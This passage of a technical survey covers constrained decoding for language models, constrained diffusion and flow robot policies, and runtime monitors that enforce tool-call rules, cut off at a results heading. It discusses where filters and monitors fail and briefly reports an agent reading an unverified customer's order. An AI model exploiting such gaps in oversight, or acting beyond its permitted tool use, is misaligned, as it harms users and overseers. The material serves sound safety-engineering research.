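*Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts from one valid output and repeatedly considers replacing it. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the software keeps part of the current output $w$, or none of it, and generates the rest again under the mask to get a candidate $w'$. It accepts the candidate with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{\pi(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right\},$$

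where $q(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$. The unknown total probability of valid outputs would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. No estimate of $h$ is necessary.

Suppose the software generates every five-bit candidate from scratch, proposing 11111 with probability 1/2 and each other valid string with probability 1/32. It always accepts a move away from 11111 but accepts a move to 11111 only 1 time in 16. The share of 11111 falls from 50% at the start to 26.6% after one step, 15.6% after two, and 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

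On formal-language problems, ten steps reduced the researchers' divergence score to between a half and a fifth of the score for masking, depending on how much of the output each step regenerated. Regenerating all of it worked best. The researchers also used the outputs as starting inputs for automatic bug-finding in SQLite, where variety helps. With the best version of the method, the resulting tests exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. The method always returns a valid output after a fixed number of steps, but running ten steps that each regenerate the whole output means generating eleven outputs to get one.

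### Going back

Li and colleagues' AdapTrack revises the output while generating it. When much of the probability after the current prefix turns out to be on invalid continuations, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens. It then keeps each of those tokens with probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. In the PyTorch example, ruling out `matrix_rank` lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. The method keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different one. Its proof covers the relative probabilities of outputs it has already explored. It treats unexplored branches as valid until it visits them, so a single output can still deviate from exact conditioning.

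Li and colleagues tested the method on tasks designed to provoke the problem, using 419 functions that had moved to longer names in a newer version of the TensorFlow library. They gave the version in use to the check but not to the models. With the model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B and the newer version, the top answer was correct in 7.2% of cases without a constraint, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with backtracking. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, masking scored 35.6% and backtracking 49.3%. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the same model scored 65.4% without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with backtracking.

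The method made about 20% more calls to the model than masking for the older library version and 60% more for the newer one. Backtracking by at most four to eight tokens gave nearly all the benefit.

Li and colleagues also compared divergence scores on formal-language problems, where backtracking averaged 9.97, masking 11.46 and ASAp 11.90. Like the scores for Markov chain Monte Carlo, these measure the distance to the unrestricted model. Measuring it this way adds the same unknown amount to every method's score on a given problem, so the scores show which method came closer to conditioning, but not by what factor.

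### Learning the correction in advance

The methods so far repeat much of their work for every request. In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues proposed learning $h$ once for each grammar. Their system, SHIM, uses information that masking software already computes. The *parser* tracks the position in the grammar, and the *lexer* tracks progress within the current word or symbol. A small statistical model uses both states and a candidate token to predict how likely the language model is to finish with a valid output.

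The researchers trained it on 1,000 unrestricted outputs per grammar, each labelled as valid or invalid. Fitting takes at most five minutes. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the score of every token that the mask allows. A wrong prediction can distort the distribution but can't make the output invalid, because the mask stays in place.

The researchers tested several versions on 14 grammars for small logical formulas, using the model Mistral 7B. These are the averages over the grammars, where a divergence of zero would mean exact conditioning:

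| Method | Divergence from conditioning | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was even faster than plain masking, probably because the model produced fewer long forced completions. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because ASAp improves with more samples, but ASAp was already the slowest method at that limit. In a separate test of running time alone, Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output.

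There is less evidence on larger grammars. In a test on four database queries, the logistic regression came closer to conditioning than masking did on three, but did worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. The training method also needs a model that produces valid outputs reasonably often. At the SQLite task's 0.4% success rate, 1,000 outputs would include about four valid ones to learn from.

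### Filling in many tokens at once

A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. At each step it predicts a separate probability distribution for every position, draws a complete text, keeps some of the new tokens and blanks out the rest. Masking each position separately can let invalid outputs through, as well as distorting the distribution. Suppose the output must be a two-character number, and the model gives "1" and "." equal probability in both positions. A separate mask for each position blocks neither character, because each can appear in either place, as in "1." and ".1". A quarter of the outputs are then "..", which isn't a number.

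In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) solve this by computing $h$ exactly within each step. They can do this because the model draws the positions independently, so the probability of a continuation does not depend on the text before it. They describe the permitted set with a *finite automaton*, a diagram of states in which each character or token leads from one state to the next. Working backwards from the end, the software adds up the probabilities of all valid completions from each state, then uses these totals to draw a text from left to right. In the example, $h$ is 1 after a "1" and 1/2 after a ".", so the first character should be "1" two thirds of the time. Each of the three valid numbers, "11", "1." and ".1", then has probability 1/3.

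The result is exact for each step, but an exact result for the whole process of repeated filling and blanking remains intractable. Validity doesn't depend on exactness, and every output in the experiments satisfied the constraint. On a test of function calls, the constraint raised the diffusion model Dream-7B's score from 63.9% to 71.5% correct when it always took the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. Without the constraint, only 31.2% of its random samples had a valid form. On mathematical word problems, where the constraint covered only how expressions were written, the score with the most likely tokens barely changed (39.9% against 40.2%).

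A straightforward version more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the overhead to 4% by combining neighbouring segments in parallel instead of working through the text one position at a time. But automata can't represent unlimited nesting. Existing methods for richer grammars draw candidate tokens and check them, and may find nothing valid within a fixed budget.

### Training under the mask

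A model can also learn to work well with its mask, much as a robot can train with its safety filter in place. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) generates several valid outputs for each input under the mask and uses reinforcement learning to favour the better ones. It needs no correct answers, because a frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The scoring ignores the mask, so a valid output still gets a low score if the original model assigns it a very low probability.

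The researchers tested translation into a written form of sign language, classification of scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 over an untrained model that picks the most likely allowed token at each step. On translation, the smallest model improved from 34.2 to 57.0. Generation takes no more computation than before, but changing the grammar requires retraining. The largest model was still better at finding names without the training when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once (85.7 against 78.7). Both parts of the reward matter, since training that model on the reconstruction score alone reduced its score on this task to 59.7, from 75.2 untrained.

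This method changes the policy so that masking produces better results, and it doesn't approximate the conditioned policy. The training makes it harder to preserve what the original agent would have done, but that may not matter to an operator who only cares about good valid outputs.

### Is restriction safer than filtering?

Cao and colleagues argue that restricting an agent during generation makes it safe by construction, unlike adding a filter. Their formula for the safe policy is the conditioned policy defined above, and it does work "without distorting preferences among safe alternatives", as they say. But their implementation masks one token at a time, which causes the same distortion as in the PyTorch example when an action is several tokens long.

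Their claim about safety fails because a filter with the same complete check excludes the same actions. Restriction and filtering can even be the same thing, as in rejection sampling. The agent generates actions without restriction and a check discards those that fail, which is post-hoc filtering, but the executed actions follow Cao and colleagues' formula exactly. An observer who saw only the executed actions couldn't tell which method the system used.

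If the check wrongly passes some harmful actions, sampling only permitted actions can be more dangerous than blocking failed proposals or replacing them with a harmless fallback. Suppose the policy gives these harmful actions probability $u$. A filter that blocks or replaces failed proposals executes them with probability $u$. Conditioning divides the probability of every action that passes by $p$, the total probability of those actions, so the risk rises to $u/p$. With $u = 0.1\%$ and $p = 5\%$, the risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. A filter that asks the agent to try again until a proposal passes has the same problem. Masking can raise the probability of particular actions much more. In the PyTorch example, it made `matrix_power` almost 290 times as likely.

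Masking is also harder than filtering because it requires checking unfinished actions. For example, a rule that a database query may return at most 1,000 rows can't be checked on part of the query, because the number of rows depends on the whole query and the current data. Even for rules about program code, checks on partial text can be slow. Li and colleagues had to restart generation whenever their type checker took more than a minute on one token, and they attribute some of their lower scores to the checker's limitations. A filter checks the complete action, and can do so just before execution, when information about the state is most recent.

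Restriction has practical advantages. It avoids generating actions that will fail, which matters most when $p$ is small. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, masked generation was faster than unrestricted generation (2.97 seconds against 3.40). Restriction is also the only option when each token takes effect as soon as the model produces it, as when text appears on a user's screen, because the whole output can't be checked first.

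A filter that blocks a forbidden action can also report the attempt and the reason, while a mask makes the agent choose something else and leaves no record of the attempt unless the software logs how much probability the mask removed. For example, if the assistant that may refund at most $50 tries to refund $500 and writes the amount one digit at a time, the mask allows "5" and "50" but blocks the next zero. The result is a valid $50 refund that nobody requested, the same as clipping would produce.

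If no action is permitted, a mask leaves nothing to choose from and rejection sampling never stops. A restricted agent therefore needs an action that is always permitted, just as a filter needs a fallback. For an assistant, this can be a call that asks the user what to do. That call would also give the assistant an alternative to the $50 refund, provided that it can choose the call before it starts writing the amount.

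## Constrained sampling from diffusion and flow-matching policies

Many recent robot policies use diffusion to generate continuous actions. They start from random numbers and turn them step by step into a movement like those in recorded demonstrations. The limits on that movement often appear only after training. For instance, the robot may have to open a drawer with a wine glass beside it, although none of the demonstrations included a glass. Ideally, the robot would then sample from the policy conditioned on missing the glass, which excludes movements that hit it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

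### From noise to a movement

Each action of such a policy is a *chunk*, a short sequence of commands. The policy in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) generates 16 commands at a time. The robot executes the first six, which takes about 0.2 seconds, then takes new camera images and generates another chunk. For an arm with seven joints, a chunk of 16 commands contains 112 numbers.

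*Flow matching* is one way to train such a policy. The training software takes a demonstrated chunk $a_1$ and a list of random numbers $a_0$ of the same length, and mixes them:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A neural network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the camera images, and learns to predict $a_1 - a_0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the policy draws fresh noise at $t = 0$ and moves it in small steps along the predicted direction until $t = 1$. Ten steps are often enough. Diffusion policies are similar, but their network predicts the noise in the chunk. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which each step removes some of that noise and adds a little fresh noise.

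The starting noise matters because demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around an object on the left and half on the right, a policy that output their average would hit the object. A flow policy takes one route or the other, depending on its starting noise.

### Why restricting the density is hard

Restricting a bell curve to permitted actions only requires cutting off the rest and rescaling what remains, but a flow policy has no simple formula to cut. It generates actions by passing noise through a large network several times. Software can calculate the density of a given chunk of actions, but that doesn't provide a way to sample only permitted chunks.

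A correction similar to the one for language models applies to diffusion and flow-matching policies. Let $h(a_t)$ be the probability that the policy, continuing from the partly denoised chunk $a_t$, produces a permitted chunk. The policy conditioned on producing a permitted chunk would shift each denoising step in the direction that increases $\log h$. As with text, computing $h$ takes a lot of computation.

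*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can do this kind of conditioning efficiently in every case. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Roughly, if $f$ is a one-way function, a model can easily produce a random string $s$ together with $f(s)$ by picking $s$ first, but sampling only outputs with a particular value of $f(s)$ would require inverting $f$. Under a stronger assumption of the same kind, rejection sampling is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

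The theorem concerns conditioning on noisy measurements, such as reconstructing an image from a partial scan, but a permitted set that fixes part of the output can cause the same difficulty. Avoiding a glass on a table is a much simpler condition than a cryptographic puzzle, so approximate methods may still work well on robots.

### Gradient guidance and the average of two routes

*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) describes *gradient guidance* as the most common approximation. The designer writes a penalty that grows as the arm approaches the obstacle, and the sampler shifts the chunk at every step in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty has to be smooth because a yes-or-no limit has no gradient to follow. As a result, it discourages contact but doesn't rule it out.

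The penalty is also meaningful only for a finished action chunk, but during sampling the chunk is still partly noise. Guidance therefore evaluates the penalty at the policy's current estimate of the finished chunk, which is an average over all the chunks the noisy one could become.

Suppose a chunk is a single number, −1 for passing a glass on the left and 1 for passing it on the right, and the policy picks each half the time. The glass occupies the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so both routes are safe and no correction is necessary. At $t = 0.2$, a partly denoised value of 0.1 could still become either route. The average of the two routes, weighted by their probabilities given this value, is 0.03, which is near the centre of the glass. Guidance based on this average applies a large correction to avoid a collision, although the policy would never have produced 0.03 as its final output.

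For a weak penalty $L$, the sampler should use the average slope over the possible outcomes, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(a_1)]$, which is zero in this example. Instead, it uses the slope at the average outcome, $\nabla L(\mathbb{E}[a_1])$. A steeper penalty resembles the real limit more closely but tends to increase the error. In a robot-arm example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, two sets of joint angles put the hand within 0.02 mm of the same point, but their average puts it 31 cm away.

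### Projecting at the end or along the way

Projecting only the finished chunk requires one correction. If the projection is exact, the result is permitted, but it may be a movement the policy would almost never make, such as one that avoids the glass but misses the drawer handle.

The alternative is to correct the chunk after every step, so that the network can respond to each correction. For convex permitted sets, *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shortens any step that would leave the set so that it stops at the boundary, both in training and at run time. It executed no forbidden actions in tests on four manipulation tasks. With limits on position only, it raised one model's average success rate from 75.25% without limits to 80.25%, and lowered another's from 83.25% to 82.00%. Ordinary projection lowered the first model's rate by half a percentage point and the second's by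 seven, so the effect of projection on behaviour depends heavily on the model.

Correcting every step can be slow. *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling* (Trupin and Xue, May 2026) presents a scheduler that chooses which steps to correct. It measures how far each step has taken the sample from the permitted set, and projects the sample back onto the set only if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how many steps and corrections remain. With 100 steps and 25 corrections left, for example, the scheduler corrects a violation if it would rank among the largest quarter of violations from the same point onwards in earlier calibration runs.

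One test of the scheduler used an existing diffusion planner that projects after every update. With 75% fewer corrections, the scheduler achieved 71.2% of the reduction in sampling-path error that comes from projecting after every update instead of only at the end. The same number of corrections at regular intervals achieved 51.4%. These percentages don't measure safety or task success. In six simpler tests on curved surfaces, the scheduler always reduced path error more than regular corrections did, but its final output was clearly closer to the every-update result in only three.

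The scheduler applies fewer projections, but this may not save time. If there is no direct formula for the distance to the permitted set, the scheduler has to compute a projection to decide whether to apply it.

The study treats projection after every step as the ideal. That is questionable for robots, because they never execute the intermediate samples. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) argues that constraining those samples is unnecessary for safety and distorts the result. Its main evidence comes from experiments with barrier functions.

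### Barrier functions during denoising

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a control barrier function to the denoising process. The policy generates a path as a list of waypoints. At each denoising step, a quadratic program finds the smallest change to the step that makes every waypoint satisfy the barrier condition. The condition is the same as for the car, except that time is measured in denoising steps instead of seconds. The path starts as noise and usually violates the limits, so the condition also has to bring it into the permitted set before denoising ends.

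With the simplest barrier condition, a violation shrinks exponentially, so a tiny violation can remain after any finite number of steps. Xiao and colleagues' maze paths ended with violations of less than a millionth, which they attribute to computation errors or sampling effects. Yang and colleagues use a condition that brings the violation to zero in finite time. If a violation $v$ starts at $v_0$ and shrinks at the rate $\epsilon v^{\rho}$, with $\rho$ between zero and one, it reaches zero after a time of $v_0^{1-\rho}/(\epsilon(1-\rho))$.

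The guarantee covers the waypoints, not the robot's motion between them. It also doesn't account for the robot's dynamics, so the robot may be unable to follow the path. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş et al., 2026) addresses this by using a predictive controller to refine the path at every denoising step.

A path can also satisfy the limits at every waypoint and still be useless. For example, the barrier may push one waypoint to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right, so that both are permitted but the path between them crosses the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues call this a *local trap* and propose two variants of SafeDiffuser that enforce the limits more loosely in the early denoising steps.

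Yang and colleagues tested all three versions 100 times each in a maze with two round obstacles. Using a somewhat broader definition of a trap, they found traps in 100% of the paths from the basic version and in 72% and 69% of those from the two variants. They found none in the paths from their method, SafeFlowMatcher, which first generates a path without limits, often in a single step, and then applies the barrier function while refining it. A version with four refinement steps took 0.023 seconds per path, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

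### CS-Pi: from projection back to the policy

Rejection sampling avoids all these distortions but is impractical when permitted chunks are rare. *BayesFP* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that generate many chunks in parallel, copying promising ones and dropping others. Bhattacharya and colleagues object that such methods need more chunks as the permitted set shrinks, and that these methods score half-finished chunks using the same averaged estimate that guidance uses.

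In November 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues combined rejection and projection in an algorithm called CS-Pi. It uses the projection as the starting point for another draw:

1. Draw a chunk $a$ from the policy as usual.
2. Find the nearest permitted chunk $a_c$ and the distance $\delta = \|a - a_c\|$.
3. If $\delta$ is within a small tolerance, execute $a$ and stop.
4. Otherwise, set $n = k/(k+\delta)$ and mix the projection with fresh noise $\varepsilon$:

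$$a_n = n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\varepsilon.$$

5. Run the unmodified policy from time $n$ to time 1 to get a new chunk $a$, and return to step 2.
6. If no draw has passed after a fixed number of rounds, execute the projection of the last one.

CS-Pi adds more noise the further the projection moved the draw, so the next draw lands nearby after a small correction but can take a different route after a large one. In theory, each new draw follows the policy's own distribution multiplied by a bell curve centred near the projection, with standard deviation $\delta/k$. This holds exactly only for a particular kind of random resampling, not for the usual deterministic steps.

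The parameter $k$ determines whether the algorithm behaves more like rejection or projection. In the example with two routes, suppose a box blocks everything to the left of −0.2. If the policy draws −1, projection moves it by $\delta = 0.8$ to −0.2, a permitted value that the policy never produces. With $k = 1$, $n$ is 0.56 and the mixture is $-0.11 + 0.44\varepsilon$. Because the example is symmetric, the policy turns positive mixtures into 1 and negative ones into −1, so the next draw takes the right-hand route with 40% probability.

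With $k = 0.1$ that probability is 49%, almost the same as for a completely new draw. As $k$ approaches zero, the algorithm becomes rejection sampling. With $k = 10$ the probability is 0.6%, and after five rounds the robot nearly always executes −0.2, as it would with plain projection. Real policies vary around each route, so their draws can also approach the permitted set gradually, which allows larger values of $k$ to work. Setting $k = 50$ gave results within 1.2 percentage points of the best setting in four of five simulated tests and 4.3 points below it in the fifth.

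### How well CS-Pi works

Bhattacharya and colleagues first tested an agent that crosses a plane to reach a goal. The demonstrations used several routes, and they then added obstacles in six arrangements the policy had not encountered. They ran each method 200 times per arrangement and counted the runs that stayed entirely within the region the demonstrations covered.

In a second simulation, a seven-joint arm had to take a 4 cm cube from a shelf and place it on a table, again with new obstacles. This test had 150 tasks. In both tests, safe success means completing the task without a collision. All figures are percentages:

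| Method | Plane: safe success | Plane: within demonstrated region | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5.2 | 80.0 | 3.3 | 80.0 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| Rejection | 79.4 | 75.0 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Projection at the end | 99.8 | 64.0 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0 | 83.0 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 8.0 |
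| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 3.3 |

On the plane, SafeDiffuser had slightly higher safe success than CS-Pi and stayed within the demonstrated region almost as often, with a third as many runs of the network (92 against 283). Plain projection was also slightly safer than CS-Pi and needed only 52 runs, while rejection needed almost 74,000.

CS-Pi's advantage appeared in the shelf tasks, where it reached its goal 84.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% for projection, which often kept the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. The score of 81.3% was probably slightly high by chance, since four repeat evaluations averaged 75.8%.

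CS-Pi was also the only method with a last-resort projection. Without it, CS-Pi scored 74.0%, still well ahead of the others. Rejection stopped after 100 redraws and would probably have collided less often if it had used the same backup. CS-Pi took 76 seconds of computation per shelf task, compared with 49 for projection and 22 for guidance.

A smaller experiment shows why drawing again helps. The policy had two equally likely clusters of actions, and an obstacle completely covered one of them. Of the 241 draws that landed in the blocked cluster, CS-Pi moved 85.9% to the other one, close to the 92.5% for exact rejection sampling. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher (at its published settings) moved none, and instead returned permitted actions at the edge of the obstacle, where the policy rarely samples. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses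 the same problem by giving the filter several possible routes and their probabilities, instead of a single proposed route.

The final test ran an existing policy on a real robot arm, with no further training. The arm had to pick up an apple and put it on a blue plate without touching other objects. CS-Pi succeeded safely in 55% of trials, projection in 40%, guidance in 25% and the unrestricted policy in 10%. Each method had only 20 trials, so CS-Pi led projection by 11 successes to 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The test did not include rejection.

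### What CS-Pi doesn't guarantee

Nobody has proved that the loop converges. On average the draws moved closer to the permitted set, but in one difficult arrangement on the plane they stopped improving. Any hard guarantee therefore depends on the last-resort projection being exact. On the real arm, CS-Pi used this projection for 4.8% of chunks, and the corrected movements still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm.

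The guarantee also depends on the obstacle map. In the robot test, the software estimated the obstacles' positions from one camera at the start of each trial and treated them as stationary. The arm also lagged behind its commands, so it could still hit something while executing a chunk with no planned collision. CS-Pi also requires a way to compute the nearest permitted chunk. When a check returns only yes or no, there is no obvious way to do this, and *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) instead trains a safeguard from those results.

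CS-Pi doesn't look beyond the current chunk. Its tests permitted any collision-free chunk, even if no safe continuation existed. The half-second collision test for the car has the same flaw. A designer could require every chunk to end in a verified stop, but that would make the projection harder to compute.

Römer and colleagues verify such a stop separately. Their filter changes the robot's speed but not the path chosen by the policy. It checks up to a thousand times a second whether the robot can continue briefly and then brake along that path without endangering anyone. If the robot can't, the filter makes it brake immediately. The guarantee assumes limits on how fast people move and on measurement errors.

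The filter was tested on an arm that sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs, compared with 43% for a barrier-function filter, which often pushed the arm into positions unlike any in the demonstrations. Braking works when the obstacle will move away, but if a stationary object such as a wine glass is in the robot's path, the robot stops and waits until the policy proposes another route.

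## Rules about the order of actions, and limits on tool calls

The checks described so far take a state and a proposed action. Many limits on tool calls also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a customer-service agent may read an order only after it has confirmed who the customer is. The same call, with the same order number, can be permitted or forbidden, so checking the call alone isn't enough.

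The check therefore needs memory. One bit is enough for the rule "never send a message after reading a file". *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this rule as a machine with two states, called a *security automaton*. The machine starts in a state that allows every action. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to the second state, which allows everything except sending.

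The permitted set depends on the pair $(s, q)$, where $q$ is the current state of the memory, instead of on $s$ alone, and the earlier definitions still apply. The counter that timed the hot-water tank's valve was the same kind of memory.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Security researchers call a filter that follows a whole run a *monitor*. The simplest monitor checks each action just before it executes and can intervene only by halting the program. Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

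Write a run as a *trace* $\sigma = a_1 a_2 a_3 \dots$, which may be finite or infinite, and write a rule as the set $P$ of traces it allows. The rule is a *safety property* if every violation shows on a finite history:

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \tau,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ actions of the trace. "Authenticate before reading an order" is a safety property, because once the agent has read the order, no later authentication undoes the violation. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is not. However long a customer has waited, service may still come, so no finite history proves a violation. Rules like this, which every finite history can still go on to satisfy, are called *liveness properties*.

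Schneider argues that a monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. This excludes some rules about secrecy. Whether a published number reveals somebody's salary depends on whether a different salary would have changed the number, and a single run doesn't show that. The monitor also can't observe later actions. If the history so far breaks the rule, the monitor must halt the program even if the next action would have put things right, because the run might end there. Finally, the monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt programs can enforce only safety properties.

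A monitor can still partly enforce other rules. After a customer has paid, it can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except serving that customer. But it can't make the program serve the customer, because the program can stop.

Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since a 61-second wait is a violation that nothing can repair. But a monitor can't prevent that violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule limits the number of program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it.

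### Holding actions back and adding new ones

The filters in earlier sections do more than halt the run. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert actions of their own. A monitor that can do both is called an *edit automaton*. A filter that replaces a forbidden action with a fallback suppresses one action and inserts another.

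These powers alone don't make any new rules enforceable if the monitor must leave compliant runs unchanged. For example, a rule might require an agent to close every file it opens. If the agent opens a file and closes it ten steps later, the run complies, so the monitor has to allow the opening when it happens. But if the agent opens the file and then does nothing more, the file stays open, because the monitor has already allowed the opening and has no further action to react to.

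The result changes if the monitor has information about how runs end. Suppose every run ends with a stop signal, which a timeout produces if the agent hangs. The monitor can then wait for the signal and insert the missing command to close the file, which enforces a rule that isn't a safety property.

A monitor can also enforce more rules if it is allowed to alter compliant runs. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. Their monitor holds back the customer's "take" action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer tries to take apples and doesn't pay at once, the monitor issues a warning and doesn't release the apples. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

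Holding back an action works only if the agent doesn't need the result to continue. An agent can carry on while an outgoing email waits in a queue, but not while a search query is waiting. A monitor also can't insert an action it is unable to perform, such as signing a contract for somebody whose private key it doesn't have.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

The printer example fails because the monitor can observe the passage of time but can't prevent it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They compare two rules, both of them safety properties:

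- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must answer every request within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the login rule. It can't prevent the failure or the ticks of the clock, but it can count the ticks and refuse logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the deadline, because a tick completes the violation and the monitor can't prevent ticks. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce a rule only if every violation begins with an action the monitor can prevent.

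For most tool calls, a monitor can wait until the agent attempts the forbidden call and block it then, because a deletion or a refund doesn't happen unless the call goes out. The car's filter has to act earlier, because hitting the wall is an event like the tick, which no filter can block.

Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give a general condition for systems that include events nobody can prevent. Let $L$ be the set of histories that can physically occur, $K$ the set that the designer wants to allow (including the beginnings of all its members), and $\Sigma_u$ the set of unpreventable events. The designer's rule is *controllable* if

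$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K.$$

If an event that nobody can prevent follows an allowed history, the longer history must also be allowed. This applies the idea of an invariant set to histories instead of states.

If a rule fails the test, there is always a largest part of it that passes. To find it, a computer deletes every history that an unpreventable event could turn into a violation and repeats this on what remains, much as when computing a shield. For the deadline rule, it deletes "a request, then three ticks", because a fourth tick could follow. It then has to delete "a request, then two ticks", and so on, back to the request itself. This leaves only a system that never accepts requests. A monitor can enforce that, but nobody would want it. A monitor that could insert the answer itself would do much better.

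Ramadge and Wonham describe a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze where a controller can lock every door but one. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to where they started. In the computed solution, as soon as one animal leaves its starting room, the controller locks the other one in. This gives the animals as much freedom as possible under those two requirements, given the door that cannot be locked.

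For an agent that makes tool calls, the unpreventable events include user messages, tool results, and changes that other people make to the same data.

### How Agent-C enforces an order

Agent-C applies this theory to language models. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a simulated customer, Sofia Li, who wants to return a digital camera. The retailer's policy requires the agent to start by confirming a customer's identity, either by email address or by name and postcode. In one test, an agent with a competing safeguard immediately called `get_order_details` and told the unverified customer what was in the order.

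In Agent-C, developers write each rule using a small set of templates. *Before* requires an earlier call, and *After* requires a later one. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, *Exists* requires at least one call, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. A rule can refer to what an earlier call returned, and to current data that the tools provide through special read-only functions.

The authentication rule uses *Before*. The software translates it into a logic formula about the trace, which in simplified notation is

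$$\forall t:\ \text{call}_t = \text{details}(o)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists t' < t:\ \text{call}_{t'} = \text{find\_user} \,\wedge\, \text{out}_{t'} \ne \text{error} \,\wedge\, \text{owner}(o) = \text{out}_{t'}.$$

If the agent reads the details of order $o$ at step $t$, then at some earlier step it must have looked up a user by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the user it returned must own the order. (The full rule also requires that the order exist.)

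When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the formula to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. There are three cases to consider for Sofia's order:

- The agent proposes to read the order as its first call. There is no earlier step $t'$, so the formula can't be true, and Agent-C rejects the call.
- The agent first looks up Sofia's email address and receives her user ID. It then proposes the same call, the owner of the order matches the ID, and the call executes.
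- Another customer identifies himself correctly and asks about Sofia's order. The lookup succeeded, but the owner doesn't match, so Agent-C rejects the call.

The solver checks whether *some* continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. This makes no difference for a *Before* rule, because no later action can supply a missing earlier step. But under an *After* rule, such as "close every file you open", opening a file passes the check because the agent could still close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks the rules again with an end marker added to the trace. If a file is still open, the run ends in an error state, and the proof of compliance doesn't cover runs that end this way. Agent-C doesn't insert the missing call, so it can't guarantee that the file gets closed.

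### Finding a call that passes

After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model try again. With open models, whose token probabilities are available, it generates the tool's name first and then one argument at a time. It checks partial calls only for grammar and data types, and if an argument has the wrong type, the model rewrites just that argument. The solver runs once the call is complete, and if it finds a violation, Agent-C starts again from the tool's name. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so for these models Agent-C works as an ordinary filter with retries, sending the whole prompt again each time.

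Neither version samples from the agent's distribution conditioned on compliance. Agent-C penalises repeats of a rejected call, which speeds up the search but changes the relative probabilities of the remaining calls.

Going back within a call used fewer tokens and worked somewhat better than starting over. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of retail tasks completed within the rules from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut the average output from 600 tokens per step to 359.

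If the retries run out, Agent-C issues a call that only records an error message, which the model receives at its next step. A call executes only if the solver confirms that the trace can comply, so Agent-C discards the call if the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer.

### Results on τ-bench

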